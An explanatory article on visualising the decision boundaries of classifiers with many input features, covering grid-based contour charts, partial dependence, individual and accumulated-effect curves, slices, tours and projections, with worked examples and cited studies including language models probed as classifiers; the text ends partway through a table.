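# Visualising the decision boundaries of classifiers with many input features: contour charts, slices, projections and the evidence that they help

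## What a decision boundary is, and why it is hard to draw with many features

A classifier is a function that takes a fixed number of measurements, called features, and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is a program that sorts telescope images into stars and galaxies. The number of features is written n. A textbook exercise might have two features, while a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, because the brightness of each pixel counts as one feature. Each possible input is a point in a space with n axes. The classifier divides that space into regions by label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries.

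A drawing of the decision boundaries shows which inputs get which label, and where a small change in the input would change the label. A few lines of code can produce this drawing for two features, but nobody can make a complete one for ten, and every method for many features leaves out most of the space.

### Scores, zones and boundaries

Most classifiers take an input x, which is a list of n numbers, compute a score s_c(x) for each label c, and return the label f(x) with the highest score. A decision zone is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives the same label. A decision boundary is the surface between zones, where the two highest scores are equal. For example, an input whose three labels score 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 lies on a boundary, but one whose labels score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 does not, because the tied scores are not the highest.

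A yes/no classifier with a single output F(x) needs only one threshold t. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, define the "yes" region as the inputs where F(x) is above t, the "no" region as the inputs where it is below t, and the boundary as the inputs where it equals t.

The region a classifier assigns to one label can be in several pieces. Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, gives the example of a neural network with two input features and one hidden layer of eight units. After training, the network assigns one label to two separate patches of the plane and the other label to the rest.

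When the scores are probabilities that add up to one, the probability of the winning label serves as the classifier's confidence.

### A worked example with two features

Take an invented lender who wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The first feature, x₁, is the number of years in the current job. The second, x₂, is monthly income in thousands. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability:

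z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts the sum z, which can be any number, into a probability p between 0 and 1. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) shows that z is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p).

Suppose training produces the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 and the constant b = −8. The probability is 0.5 exactly when z = 0, so the decision boundary is the straight line x₁ + 2x₂ = 8.

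- An applicant with two years in the job and an income of 2 has z = 2 + 4 − 8 = −2 and p ≈ 0.12. The label is "will not repay", with confidence 0.88.
- An applicant with four years and an income of 3 has z = 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 and p ≈ 0.88. The label is "will repay", and the odds are e², about 7.4 to 1.
- An applicant with two years and an income of 3 has z = 0 and sits on the line.

All applicants with p ≈ 0.88 lie on another straight line, x₁ + 2x₂ = 10, parallel to the boundary. A contour chart shows lines of equal score like this one.

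The model's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, even for applicants unlike any the lender has seen. An applicant with forty years in the job and an income of 50 gets z = 132, which gives a probability so close to 1 that standard floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 1. Ting gives an example from astronomy, where a model trained only to separate stars from galaxies may label a quasar as one or the other with near certainty.

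### How software draws the two-feature picture

The lender's boundary has a convenient formula, but most classifiers' boundaries do not, so plotting software evaluates the model at many points and colours in the result. A typical tool is *DecisionBoundaryDisplay* in scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for Python. It finds the smallest and largest value of each feature in the data, widens the range by a margin, and places 100 values along each axis to make a grid of 10,000 points. It runs the classifier at every point and colours the chart by score or, when there are more than two labels, by the label that scores highest. For a yes/no classifier that outputs probabilities, the decision boundary is the contour at 0.5. Users usually plot their data points over the chart.

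The grid spacing limits how much detail the plot can show. If the job-years axis runs from −1 to 11, neighbouring grid points are about 0.12 years apart, and a zone thinner than that can fall between them and be missed. A finer grid fixes this with little extra computation.

The tool accepts only data with two features. The standard Iris dataset has four measurements per flower, so scikit-learn's own example trains a new classifier on just the first two. The resulting chart is accurate for that classifier, but it is of little help in understanding one that uses all four measurements.

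### Why the grid fails

Each additional feature multiplies the number of grid points by 100. Three features need a million evaluations, five need ten billion, and ten need 10²⁰. At a billion evaluations per second, the last would take about 3,000 years. Ting does the same calculation for grids over probability distributions and concludes that the approach is practical in one or two dimensions. Even a coarser grid with only two values per pixel, dark and bright, needs 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations, roughly 10²³⁶, for the 28 by 28 image.

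Faster computers would not solve the drawing problem. Logistic regression with ten features needs no grid, because its boundary has an exact formula: the weighted sum of the ten features plus a constant equals zero. The boundary still cannot be drawn on a page because it has too many dimensions. One equation in n variables removes one degree of freedom, so the boundary of an n-feature logistic regression has n − 1 dimensions. It is a line when n is 2, a plane when n is 3, and a nine-dimensional flat surface when n is 10.

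A boundary that bends usually has n − 1 dimensions too. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that makes the output piecewise linear, provided the network and the threshold satisfy a technical condition. Grigsby and Lindsey had already shown that almost all such networks satisfy the part that concerns the network. The threshold fails its part when it equals the output on a piece of the input space where the output is constant. For example, if a network returned exactly 0 over a whole region and the threshold was also 0, the boundary would include that entire region.

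With three features, a perspective drawing can still show the boundary, which is a surface. With four or more, the boundary has at least three dimensions, too many to show in full in a flat picture. *DeepView* (2019), which presents a method for visualising deep networks, notes that the full classifier does not fit into two dimensions and that an unguided projection loses a drastic amount of information.

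### Ways round the problem

If the lender adds a third feature, x₃, the number of earlier loans the applicant has repaid, with weight 3, the boundary becomes the plane x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 8. One can still chart job-years against income, but only after choosing a value for x₃. At x₃ = 0 the line is x₁ + 2x₂ = 8, as before, and the applicant with two years and an income of 2 has a 12% chance of repaying. At x₃ = 2 the line moves to x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, and an applicant with the same years and income has a 98% chance. Both charts are correct, but each shows the classifier at only one value of x₃.

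The simplest way to draw a decision boundary with many features is to plot two of them and hold the others fixed. A variant averages the classifier's output over the other features instead, as partial dependence charts do.

A slice shows the classifier's output on a flat plane through the input space. The plane can lie at any angle, so each axis can combine many features, but the slice shows nothing off the plane. Wang compares this to the way radiologists build up an idea of an organ from the flat sections of a scan, to argue that people should be able to choose which part of the input space they are looking at.

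A projection starts from the data rather than from a plane through the feature space. It places each many-feature data point at a position in two dimensions, usually so that similar points land close together. If the points are coloured by the classifier's label, same-coloured clusters often stand out in the resulting scatterplot. The plot doesn't show how the classifier behaves between the points.

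Decision maps colour the blank space between the plotted points. To do this, they need an inverse projection, a learned rule that turns any position in the picture back into a full input. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) gives the colour of a pixel y as f(P⁻¹(y)), where P⁻¹ converts the pixel into an input with all n features and f is the classifier, whose label sets the colour.

### Intrinsic dimension

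Projections and decision maps rest on the assumption that the data do not really use all n dimensions. If we photograph a teapot on a turntable at every angle, in 28 by 28 pixels, each photograph has 784 features, but only the angle varies, so the photographs trace a single closed curve through the 784-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the points really vary, which is 1 for the teapot photographs. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) cites a common description of it as the "minimum number of parameters necessary to describe the data".

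They also explain why the description is too loose. A curve with enough bends can pass through any finite set of points, so by that wording every dataset would have dimension 1. Strictly, the intrinsic dimension is a property of the process that generates the data, and analysts can only estimate it from the sample. Small samples also mislead because the data from fifty patients with a thousand measurements each always lie in a flat space of at most 49 dimensions, whatever the biology.

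Low intrinsic dimension makes decision boundaries easier to draw, up to a point. If the data lie on a two-dimensional sheet inside the input space, the boundary ordinarily crosses the sheet in curves, which can be drawn in a flat picture. But many datasets vary in far more than two directions. A classifier also labels inputs off the sheet, such as an upside-down teapot or a photograph with a few altered pixels. A picture of the sheet leaves these out, though someone checking a model for failures may care about them.

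### Fidelity and usefulness

A picture's fidelity is how well it agrees with what the classifier does. Its usefulness is how much it improves people's performance on a task involving the classifier, such as predicting the classifier's output on inputs they have not seen labelled, an ability researchers call simulatability. A computer can measure fidelity by comparing the picture with the model, but measuring usefulness requires testing people, preferably including a second group who do the same task without the picture.

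A decision map with low fidelity can mislead readers about the classifier. Watkin and colleagues trained a classifier to 95.3% accuracy on SVHN, a collection of nearly 100,000 colour photographs of digits from house numbers. They then made a decision map in the usual way, and only 25.3% of the photographs fell in a zone with the colour of the label that the classifier gave them. The map was a scatter of small islands, which a reader would have blamed on the classifier.

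The researchers' improved map raised the agreement to 85.4%, which still leaves about one photograph in seven in the wrong zone. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones, and the researchers found that these held light digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on light ones. They filtered out the brightness for those two digits, retrained, and gained 1.3% in accuracy, compared with 0.65% in earlier work that filtered all ten. A map with visible errors may therefore be useful, but the evidence is one case from the people who designed the map. Filtering only certain digits also requires knowing the label, which a new photograph doesn't have.

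High fidelity does not guarantee that a picture is useful. A slice can be exact at every pixel and still not help a reader who is asking about inputs off the plane. Readers also need to know what the positions in a picture mean. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, analysed 44 university students' answers to multiple-choice questions about scatterplots of wine data. The students got 97% right on plain chart reading. They got about 57% right when the scatterplots came from two common projection methods, principal component analysis and t-SNE, and the questions required reasoning about what the positions implied. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. One question depended on the distance between two marked points in a t-SNE plot, where long distances do not reflect distances in the original data. The study included no classifier and no group working without pictures,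 so it measures how often people misread projections, but not whether projections help anyone understand a model.

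## Contour charts of two features at a time

A contour chart draws lines through points of equal classifier score, or fills the bands between the lines with colour. It can show the whole of a classifier that has two features, but if there are ten, whoever draws the chart has to fix the other eight or average over them. This limit on what the chart contains is a more basic issue than how accurately people read the lines or bands, which experiments can test.

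### Fixing the other features, or averaging over them

Call the two charted features x₁ and x₂. To fix the others, choose constants c₃ to cₙ and run the classifier at every grid point with those constants filled in:

g(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂, c₃, …, cₙ)

Here f is the score for one label. If the classifier returns only labels, f is 1 for that label and 0 for any other. The chart is exact for those constants and requires 10,000 runs of the classifier on the usual grid.

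Jerome Friedman introduced the averaged version, partial dependence, in 2001. With N rows of data, and xᵢ₃ to xᵢₙ standing for the remaining features of row i, the formula is:

PD(x₁, x₂) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(x₁, x₂, xᵢ₃, …, xᵢₙ)

For each grid point, the software replaces only the first two features of every row in the data with the grid point's values, runs the classifier on each row, and averages the N scores. The number of runs is therefore the number of grid points times the number of rows (*Function Trees*, 2024). With 1,000 rows and the same grid, one chart takes ten million runs.

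In the lender's three-feature model, suppose half the applicants have repaid no earlier loans and half have repaid two. At two years in the job and an income of 2, the two groups have chances of 12% and 98%, but the averaged chart shows 55%. Its boundary is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, which is midway between the groups' real boundaries, x₁ + 2x₂ = 8 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, and applies to no applicant. The slope is still right, so a reader would correctly learn that both features help.

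### A rule that averaging hides completely

A much worse case has three independent features, each uniform on [−1, 1], and a classifier that returns label 1 when x₁·x₂·x₃ > 0 and label 0 otherwise.

With x₃ fixed at 0.5, the label is 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, so the chart shows two diagonal quadrants, top right and bottom left. With x₃ fixed at −0.5, it shows the other two. Each chart is exact, but a reader who saw only one would learn a rule that is wrong for half of all inputs. Plotting the data over the chart would help the reader notice the problem, because half of the points have labels that contradict the background. Holding x₃ at its average, the usual default, is worse because the average is 0, which makes the product x₁x₂x₃ 0 everywhere and leaves the chart blank.

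For any values of x₁ and x₂, x₃ is positive half the time and negative half the time, so exactly half of the scores are 1. Averaging over x₃ therefore gives a partial dependence of 0.5 everywhere. The chart is flat, although both features on it help to decide every label. The same happens for the other two pairs.

With real samples the chart is not quite flat, which can also mislead. If 520 of 1,000 rows happen to have a positive x₃, the averaged score is 0.52 in one pair of quadrants and 0.48 in the other. Software that colours each point by its more likely label will then show sharply separated quadrants, and a new sample could reverse their colours.

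In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) tested a milder case on a fitted model. In their simulated data, the outcome rises steeply with one feature when a second feature is positive and falls just as steeply when the second is negative. They trained boosted decision trees on 1,000 rows. The partial dependence curve for the first feature was nearly flat, though a scatterplot of the data showed an obvious pattern.

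### Counting the charts

Fixing the other features avoids the averaging but requires many charts. Ten features give 45 pairs. If each of the other eight features gets just three settings (low, middle and high), a single pair needs 3⁸ = 6,561 charts, and all the pairs together need 295,245. Viewing each chart for ten seconds would take 34 days without a break.

One contour chart for each pair of pixels in a 784-pixel image would mean 306,936 charts. Each would show only what happens when two pixels change and the other 782 stay fixed, which gives little information about how the classifier tells a 3 from an 8. Covering every combination of three values for each of the other pixels would take about 10³⁷³ charts per pair.

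Averaging brings ten features back down to 45 charts, but these take 450 million classifier runs with the grid and data above. According to *Woodelf++* (2026), the computation needed for the simple method, which scikit-learn also uses, grows with the square of the number of features and the square of the number of grid values. *Woodelf++* offers a faster algorithm, but only for models made of decision trees.

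### Inputs that never occur

Both kinds of chart run the classifier on made-up inputs. If the lender charts age against years in the current job, one corner of the grid holds applicants aged 20 with 30 years' service. Overwriting two features in every row also creates unrealistic combinations with the remaining features. The classifier still scores these inputs, although nothing in its training constrained those scores. This is common because features in real data are usually correlated, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out.

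*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) tested partial dependence curves on data where the true outcome was known to be x₁ + x₂². Apley fitted a decision tree to 200 points scattered tightly around the line x₂ = x₁ and drew a partial dependence curve for each feature. To get the value at a small x₁, the method averages the tree's predictions over all values of x₂, including large ones that never occur with a small x₁. The tree greatly overestimated the outcome for those combinations, so the curve for x₁ was much too high at its lower end. Apley then repeated the test with neural networks on 50 new datasets. The networks predicted well, with a cross-validated r² close to the theoretical maximum, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

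Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. The classifier does give those scores to those inputs, so someone looking for strange behaviour on strange inputs may want to see them. They are not useful for learning how the classifier treats ordinary applicants, and a contour chart shows where the ordinary inputs end only if the data points are plotted on it too.

### Individual curves

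To deal with flat averages, Goldstein and colleagues plot a separate curve for each row of data in an individual conditional expectation (ICE) chart, with one feature on the horizontal axis. Each curve shows how the score for that row would change if only the charted feature changed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves, so the ICE chart needs no extra runs of the classifier.

In the three-feature example, about half the curves in an ICE chart of x₁ jump from 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0 and the other half drop from 1 to 0. The reader can see that x₁ matters and that its effect depends on something else, but it is harder to see what. Goldstein and colleagues suggest colouring the curves by a second feature. On a standard set of Boston housing data, this showed that the predicted price tended to rise with the age of the homes in districts where homes had many rooms, and to fall elsewhere.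 In the three-feature example, colouring by the sign of x₂ leaves each colour half rising and half falling, because the direction depends on the sign of x₂·x₃. Colouring by that sign would separate the curves, but a reader would have to guess the rule first.

A chart with a thousand curves is also hard to read, and it can show only one feature, since a thousand overlaid surfaces would be illegible. The extrapolation problem remains. Goldstein and colleagues mark each row's actual value with a dot on its curve, so the reader can at least judge how far the curve extends from its own data point.

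### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed a different fix, aimed at extrapolation. Accumulated local effects (ALE) for one feature work as follows:

1. Cut the feature's range into K intervals that hold equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, run the model twice, with the feature at the interval's lower edge and at its upper edge, and the row's other features untouched. Take the difference.
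3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

A row moves only to the edges of its own interval, so the model scores inputs close to real ones. Taking the difference between a row's scores at the two edges cancels any part that depends only on x₂, such as x₂² when the outcome is x₁ + x₂². Simply averaging the scores of the rows near each value of x₁ would also pick up the effect of x₂ where x₁ and x₂ rise together.

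For two features, the intervals become rectangles. The method runs the model at the four corners of each row's rectangle, computes a difference of differences, accumulates these values, and subtracts the effect of each feature alone. This takes four model runs per row, however fine the grid is. One comparison used census data for 30,162 people, with twelve features and a model predicting who earned over $50,000. Apley's chart of age against weekly hours took 15 seconds on a laptop, while the partial dependence chart took 35 minutes with a coarser grid.

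The two methods gave nearly identical charts on that dataset, so correlation does not always spoil partial dependence. ALE also has drawbacks. Its two-feature chart shows only the pair's joint effect beyond their separate effects, and it is easy to misread. In the census chart, the value falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their hours go from 35 to 80, but their log-odds of a high income rise by about 0.6 once the separate effect of hours is added back. Because the chart leaves out the separate effects, its zero line is not the decision boundary.

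ALE does no better than partial dependence on the three-feature rule. The difference of differences is zero except in the rectangle around the origin, where it is +2 for rows with positive x₃ and −2 for rows with negative x₃, and these cancel when averaged. Apley recommends the method for effects of one or two features, and it cannot show a rule that needs three at once.

Researchers mostly use ALE for one feature at a time. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, includes ALE charts that use 20 intervals per feature and keep the other features at their observed values. The vertical axis is the feature's contribution to a patient's log relative hazard, so the charts describe a risk score and do not show a decision boundary.

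### Showing only the nearby data

The third approach again fixes the other features, but lets the reader change their values. Statisticians have drawn static versions, called conditioning plots, since the early 1990s. The R package condvis makes them interactive. The user picks values for the features not on the chart, and the package redraws the chart at those values, plotting only the data points whose other features are close to them.

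This works well for the three-feature rule. As the user moves x₃ from 0.5 to −0.5, the quadrants swap colours, and the visible points match the background at both values. A chart with no points is a sign that the classifier is extrapolating.

As the number of features grows, few or no rows lie near the chosen settings. With 1,000 rows, about 100 have x₃ within 0.1 of its setting and remain on the chart. With ten such features, eight have to match at once, and only one row in a hundred million does. Loosening the tolerance to 0.5, a quarter of the range on each side, leaves about four of the 1,000 points, and they are no longer very near. Real data leave more points than this, because rows cluster when features are correlated. The user still has at least 6,561 settings to look through, with little to indicate which ones are interesting.

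### A chart from spray physics

Engineers who simulate fuel sprays need to know what happens when two droplets collide. In *Data-driven Learning of Probabilistic Model of Binary Droplet Collision for Spray Simulation*, Xu, Yang and Zhang (2026) trained boosted decision trees on 33,540 experimental results from 26 earlier studies to predict which of eight outcomes, such as bouncing, merging or splashing, a collision would have. The classifier has five features: the Weber number (impact energy relative to surface tension), the impact parameter (how far off-centre the collision is), the Ohnesorge number (the strength of viscosity), the ratio of the droplet sizes, and the surrounding pressure.

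Their contour chart has the Weber number and the impact parameter on its axes. They ran the classifier on a 100 by 100 grid and coloured each point by the probability of the most likely outcome, so low values mark uncertain areas. Uncertainty is greatest near the boundary between bouncing and merging, which fits the experiments, since repeated collisions there can have different outcomes. But the classifier needs five inputs, and the main text does not specify the values of the other three or whether the chart averages over them.

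Xu and colleagues' data suggest that this matters. Bouncing, merging after a large deformation, and one form of separation occurred at all Ohnesorge numbers up to 0.55, while the other outcomes occurred only below 0.1. If the classifier learned this, a chart fixed at an Ohnesorge number of 0.3 should have three zones, and one fixed at 0.01 could have all eight. Few of the high-pressure experiments had a Weber number above 50, although the full dataset runs to 2,000, so most of the width of a chart fixed at high pressure would be guesswork.

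### Probing a language model on a grid

A language model can also act as a classifier. In in-context learning, the prompt lists some labelled examples and a new input, and the model continues the text with a label. If each input is just two numbers, a chart can show every feature, and the grid method from the lender's example works unchanged.

*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) charts how language models classify pairs of numbers as "Foo" or "Bar". Each chart uses a 50 by 50 grid, which takes 2,500 queries. Given 128 examples that a straight line could separate, all six models compared, including GPT-4o, produced ragged zones with stray islands. Adding examples raised accuracy on test points but did not make the zones less ragged, a problem that was not visible from accuracy alone. The boundary also moved when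 the researchers shuffled the order of the same 32 examples, and predictions flipped when they swapped the two label names. Each prompt in effect makes a different classifier, so a chart describes only the prompt used to produce it.

Zhao and colleagues tried the same on real text. They reduced each sentence to two numbers with t-SNE and put those numbers in the prompt, so the resulting charts show how a model classifies pairs of numbers and are not evidence about how it classifies sentences.

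Later work found language models with more orderly boundaries. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to predict from age and education whether a person earned over $50,000, and queried all 1,920 combinations. When they reworded the prompt 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, its predictions changed only in a narrow strip along the boundary. With the full map, they could also check what the models reported about themselves. They asked the seven models for the smallest change to a person's details that would flip the prediction, and on average the suggested change flipped it only 36% of the time.

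Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty two-feature tasks with 60 labelled points each, and had it label a 20 by 20 grid for each task. Its labels formed broad, sensible zones. A Gaussian process, a standard method that gives nearby points similar labels, gave the same label as Claude on 91.6% of grid points, and the disagreements clustered near the boundaries. Some of the contrast with Zhao and colleagues' islands may come from the method, since Garnelo and Czarnecki queried each grid ten times in different orders and kept the majority label, which removes stray label changes.

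Their two-feature charts were accurate but did not predict what the language model would do with a wider table. On eleven datasets with between 4 and 60 features, they compared the model with 252 versions of standard classifiers, and the best match agreed with it on only 64.8% of predictions. They also rewrote the two-feature tasks as tables of up to 64 columns, each a random mix of the original two features, so the data still lay on a flat two-dimensional sheet. Eight standard methods did as well as before or better, while the language model got rapidly worse.

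Free text is harder still, because there is no short list of labels. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens has about 10¹⁶⁹’⁷⁹⁰ possible decision zones. They instead sample a couple of thousand answers to each prompt and compute the squared gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely. The gap is zero on a boundary, so it can serve as the height in a contour chart. The axes are the weak point, because prompts have no natural pair of features. Liang and colleagues position the prompts by dimensionality reduction and fill in the surface between them. They correctly observe that the height at each prompt does not depend on the layout. But they also conclude that safety training makes the surface smoother, and smoothness does depend on which prompts the layout places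 next to each other.

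## Slices through the input space

A contour chart that fixes all but two features is a slice that runs parallel to two of the feature axes. To define a tilted slice, we choose an input c and two perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂, each of length 1. The position (u, v) on the chart then stands for the input

x = c + u·a₁ + v·a₂

and takes the colour of the label that the classifier gives to x. The number of classifier runs depends only on the grid, so it is the same for three features and three thousand.

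A linear projection uses the same two directions to map inputs to the chart, instead of chart points to inputs. It plots a data point x at (x·a₁, x·a₂), where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Every input has a position on the chart, and inputs that differ only in the other n − 2 directions have the same position.

### A hollow sphere in 100 dimensions

Suppose data points lie evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. The squares of each point's 100 coordinates add up to 1, so each squared coordinate averages 1/100. A projection keeps two coordinates, so the root mean square distance from the centre of the chart is √(2/100), or about 0.14. The chart shows a tight blob in the middle, although every data point is at distance 1 from the centre of the sphere. If the points filled the sphere evenly instead, the chart would look almost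 the same, because the root mean square distance would only fall from 0.141 to 0.140. In three dimensions it is 0.82 for the hollow sphere and 0.63 for the solid one, so the two are easier to tell apart.

A plane at distance d from the centre cuts the sphere in a circle of radius √(1 − d²). The radius is 1 when the plane goes through the centre, 0.8 at a distance of 0.6, and 0.14 at a distance of 0.99. One slice through the centre is enough to show that the sphere is hollow, but a slice at a distance greater than 1 misses the sphere and leaves the chart blank.

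In *Burning sage*, Laa, Cook and Lee (2020) describe the clumping of points near the centre of the chart as a general problem with projecting data with many features. They keep the projection but move the projected points along the chart's radius to spread out the middle, so the chart no longer shows true distances.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) analyses two labels whose data lie on two spheres with the same centre. The decision boundary that stays as far as possible from both is a third sphere, halfway between them. If the data spheres have radii 0.8 and 1.2 in 100 dimensions, a projection shows the two labels as overlapping blobs, with points typically 0.11 and 0.17 from the centre. A slice through the centre shows a disc of one label with radius 1, surrounded by the other label. Slices further from the centre show smaller discs, and slices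 beyond distance 1 show only the outer label.

### Distances on a tilted plane

Two inputs that are 0.3 apart on a slice are also 0.3 apart in the full input space. That doesn't mean the nearest boundary on the slice is the nearest boundary there is. Logistic regression shows how far apart the two can be, because its score on a slice has a simple formula:

z = (w·a₁)u + (w·a₂)v + (w·c + b)

On a slice through the point c along perpendicular unit vectors a₁ and a₂, a logistic regression with weights w and intercept b becomes a logistic regression with two features, so its boundary is a straight line. In the full space, the distance from c to the boundary is |w·c + b| divided by the length of w. On the slice, the divisor is instead √((w·a₁)² + (w·a₂)²), which is never larger than the length of w and is usually much smaller. With n features and a randomly tilted slice, the boundary typically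 looks about √(n/2) times as far away as it is. That factor is 7 with 100 features and 39 with the 3,072 features of a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph.

In the worst case, a slice shows no boundary. The lender's three-feature model has weights 1, 2 and 3 for years in the job, income in thousands and repaid loans. Two more years in the job exactly offset an income one thousand lower, and three more years offset one fewer repaid loan. A slice along those two trade-offs has the same score everywhere, although all three features affect the decision.

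### Tours

Showing many planes in sequence reduces the dependence on any single one. In a grand tour, which Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985, the software picks planes at random and rotates smoothly from each to the next, while the projected data points move on the screen. The viewer tries to infer the full shape from how the projection changes, as when turning an object in the hand. A later section covers experiments on how well people do this.

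Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019) combined the tour with slicing in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*. For every frame, their software computes the distance of each data point x from the current plane, which is spanned by a₁ and a₂. It subtracts the components of x along a₁ and a₂, leaving the part x′ perpendicular to the plane, and does the same for the slice's centre c to get c′. The distance is the length of x′ − c′. Points closer than a threshold h appear as bold dots and the others as faint ones.

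They tried this on a hollow sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, with a slice through a point outside the sphere, 1.2 from the centre. As the plane turned, the slice showed a ring that shrank from radius 1 to a small filled disc and then vanished. The disc was filled because the slice had some thickness and so included the whole cap of the sphere. With more features, nearly all planes through an off-centre point pass far from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a random plane through a point 0.9 from the centre typically comes no closer to the centre than 0.89.

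The slice tour also found a small pattern that statisticians had hidden in a dataset of simulated pollen measurements for a 1986 competition. The pattern is in the middle of the dataset's five features, and other points generally cover it in ordinary projections. A very thin slice revealed it, and zooming in showed that its points spell "EUREKA".

Like the interactive contour charts that plot only nearby data, the slice tour has fewer points to show as the number of features grows. For points spread evenly through a solid ball of radius R, the share that falls inside a slice through the centre is

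½ · (h/R)ⁿ⁻² · (n − (n − 2)(h/R)²)

If the slice keeps points within a distance h of the plane and h is half the ball's radius, it holds 69% of the points with three features, 27% with five, 1.6% with ten and a fraction of about 10⁻²⁸ with 100. The software compensates by using thicker slices as the number of features grows. For a ball of radius 1, the default h is 0.1 for three features and 0.46 for five. The same rule gives 0.98 for 100 features, so the slice would include points almost as far from the plane as any in the ball.

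Slices of a classifier avoid this shortage because one can run the classifier at any point on the plane, even with no data nearby. As with contour charts, though, many of the coloured inputs may never occur.

### Penguins and wines

*New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (Laa, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) describes controls that let the user drag one feature's axis on the screen to change how much that feature contributes to the two chart directions. The software then adjusts the directions so that they stay perpendicular and of length 1, which slightly changes the other features' contributions. The user can also move the slice's centre and change its thickness.

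Their example uses four body measurements of penguins from three species: Adelie, Chinstrap and Gentoo. They trained a linear discriminant analysis classifier, which produces straight boundaries between the groups, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees that each split on one measurement at a time. They then ran both on a dense grid of inputs covering the range of the data, which is still feasible with four features.

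Laa and colleagues first turned the projection until the forest's zones looked blocky. The penguins formed three separate clusters, but the zones of both models overlapped because the projection put inputs that differed in the hidden directions on top of one another. A slice through the centre, with h = 0.5 on measurements scaled to a standard deviation of 1, removed part of the overlap. Bill depth did not contribute to this view, and most of the remaining overlap cleared when they dragged it in. The two models then had nearly the same boundary between Adelie and Chinstrap but very different ones between Chinstrap and Gentoo. The forest's boundary ran so close to the Chinstrap birds that they suspected it might misclassify new ones.

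They then returned to the earlier view and moved the slice along bill depth. At 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, neither model assigned much of the slice to Gentoo, and the boundaries were similar. At 1.5 below, linear discriminant analysis labelled nearly everything Gentoo, while the forest still had zones for all three species. Real penguins with such shallow bills are mostly Gentoo, so the forest's Adelie and Chinstrap zones there cover inputs with hardly any data. Accuracy on a test set of ordinary penguins would probably not reveal this difference.

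The wine examples in the 2019 work on slice tours resemble the sphere. The classifiers were support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave the widest margin between labels and can make it curved. With three measurements per wine, the slice showed that one label's region was a rounded ball, which the projection hid. With five, the boundary between two labels looked almost straight in the projection, but the slice showed that it curved near the centre. The third label did not appear in the central slice because its region lay at the outer edge of the space.

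In all these cases the designers of the tools chose the views. The examples therefore show that revealing slices exist, but not how often an analyst would find them or see a misleading slice first. An analyst can explore the slices by hand when there are four or five features, but with thousands of pixels, dragging one axis at a time covers very little of the input space.

### Planes through photographs

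A random plane through the space of images is nearly useless for showing a classifier's decision boundary. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, shuffled the pixels of photographs and drew slices through the resulting noise. The decision regions were large and smooth, with few features of interest. The paper also proves a result that helps explain this. If a network's score cannot change too quickly as the input changes, almost all images made of random pixels get nearly the same score, and the exceptions become exponentially rarer as the number of pixels grows.

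It therefore makes sense to aim the slice at real images, most simply along a line between two of them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They computed the network's output at closely spaced blends (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂ of two images. Most lines crossed the boundary at most once. Between test images of ships that the network labelled correctly, 89% of the lines stayed entirely in the "ship" zone. Chains of these lines linked all of those images, so they belong to one connected zone. The network was modest, with 84% test accuracy, and its input was 200 numbers summarising each image instead of the pixels.

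Three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, define a plane. Somepalli and colleagues use x₂ − x₁ as the first direction. For the second, they take x₃ − x₁ and subtract its component along the first, which makes the two perpendicular. The chart covers the three images plus a margin of about 10%. Each point inside the triangle formed by the images is a weighted average of them, with equal weights at the centre. These blends are closer to real photographs than noise is, but they do not look like real photographs.

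They used these planes to test whether a network trained twice, from different random starting weights, learns the same decision zones. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, all had similar zones. Two designs that split the image into patches, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, repeatedly produced an "automobile" zone that the convolutional networks did not have.

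To measure the resemblance, Somepalli and colleagues drew 500 planes through random triplets of training images, sampled 2,500 positions on each, and counted how often two networks gave the same label. The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* sets this beside the agreement on the 10,000 test images themselves:

| Network | Agreement on test images | Agreement on planes between images |
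|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 (convolutional, very wide) | 96.2% | 86.6% |
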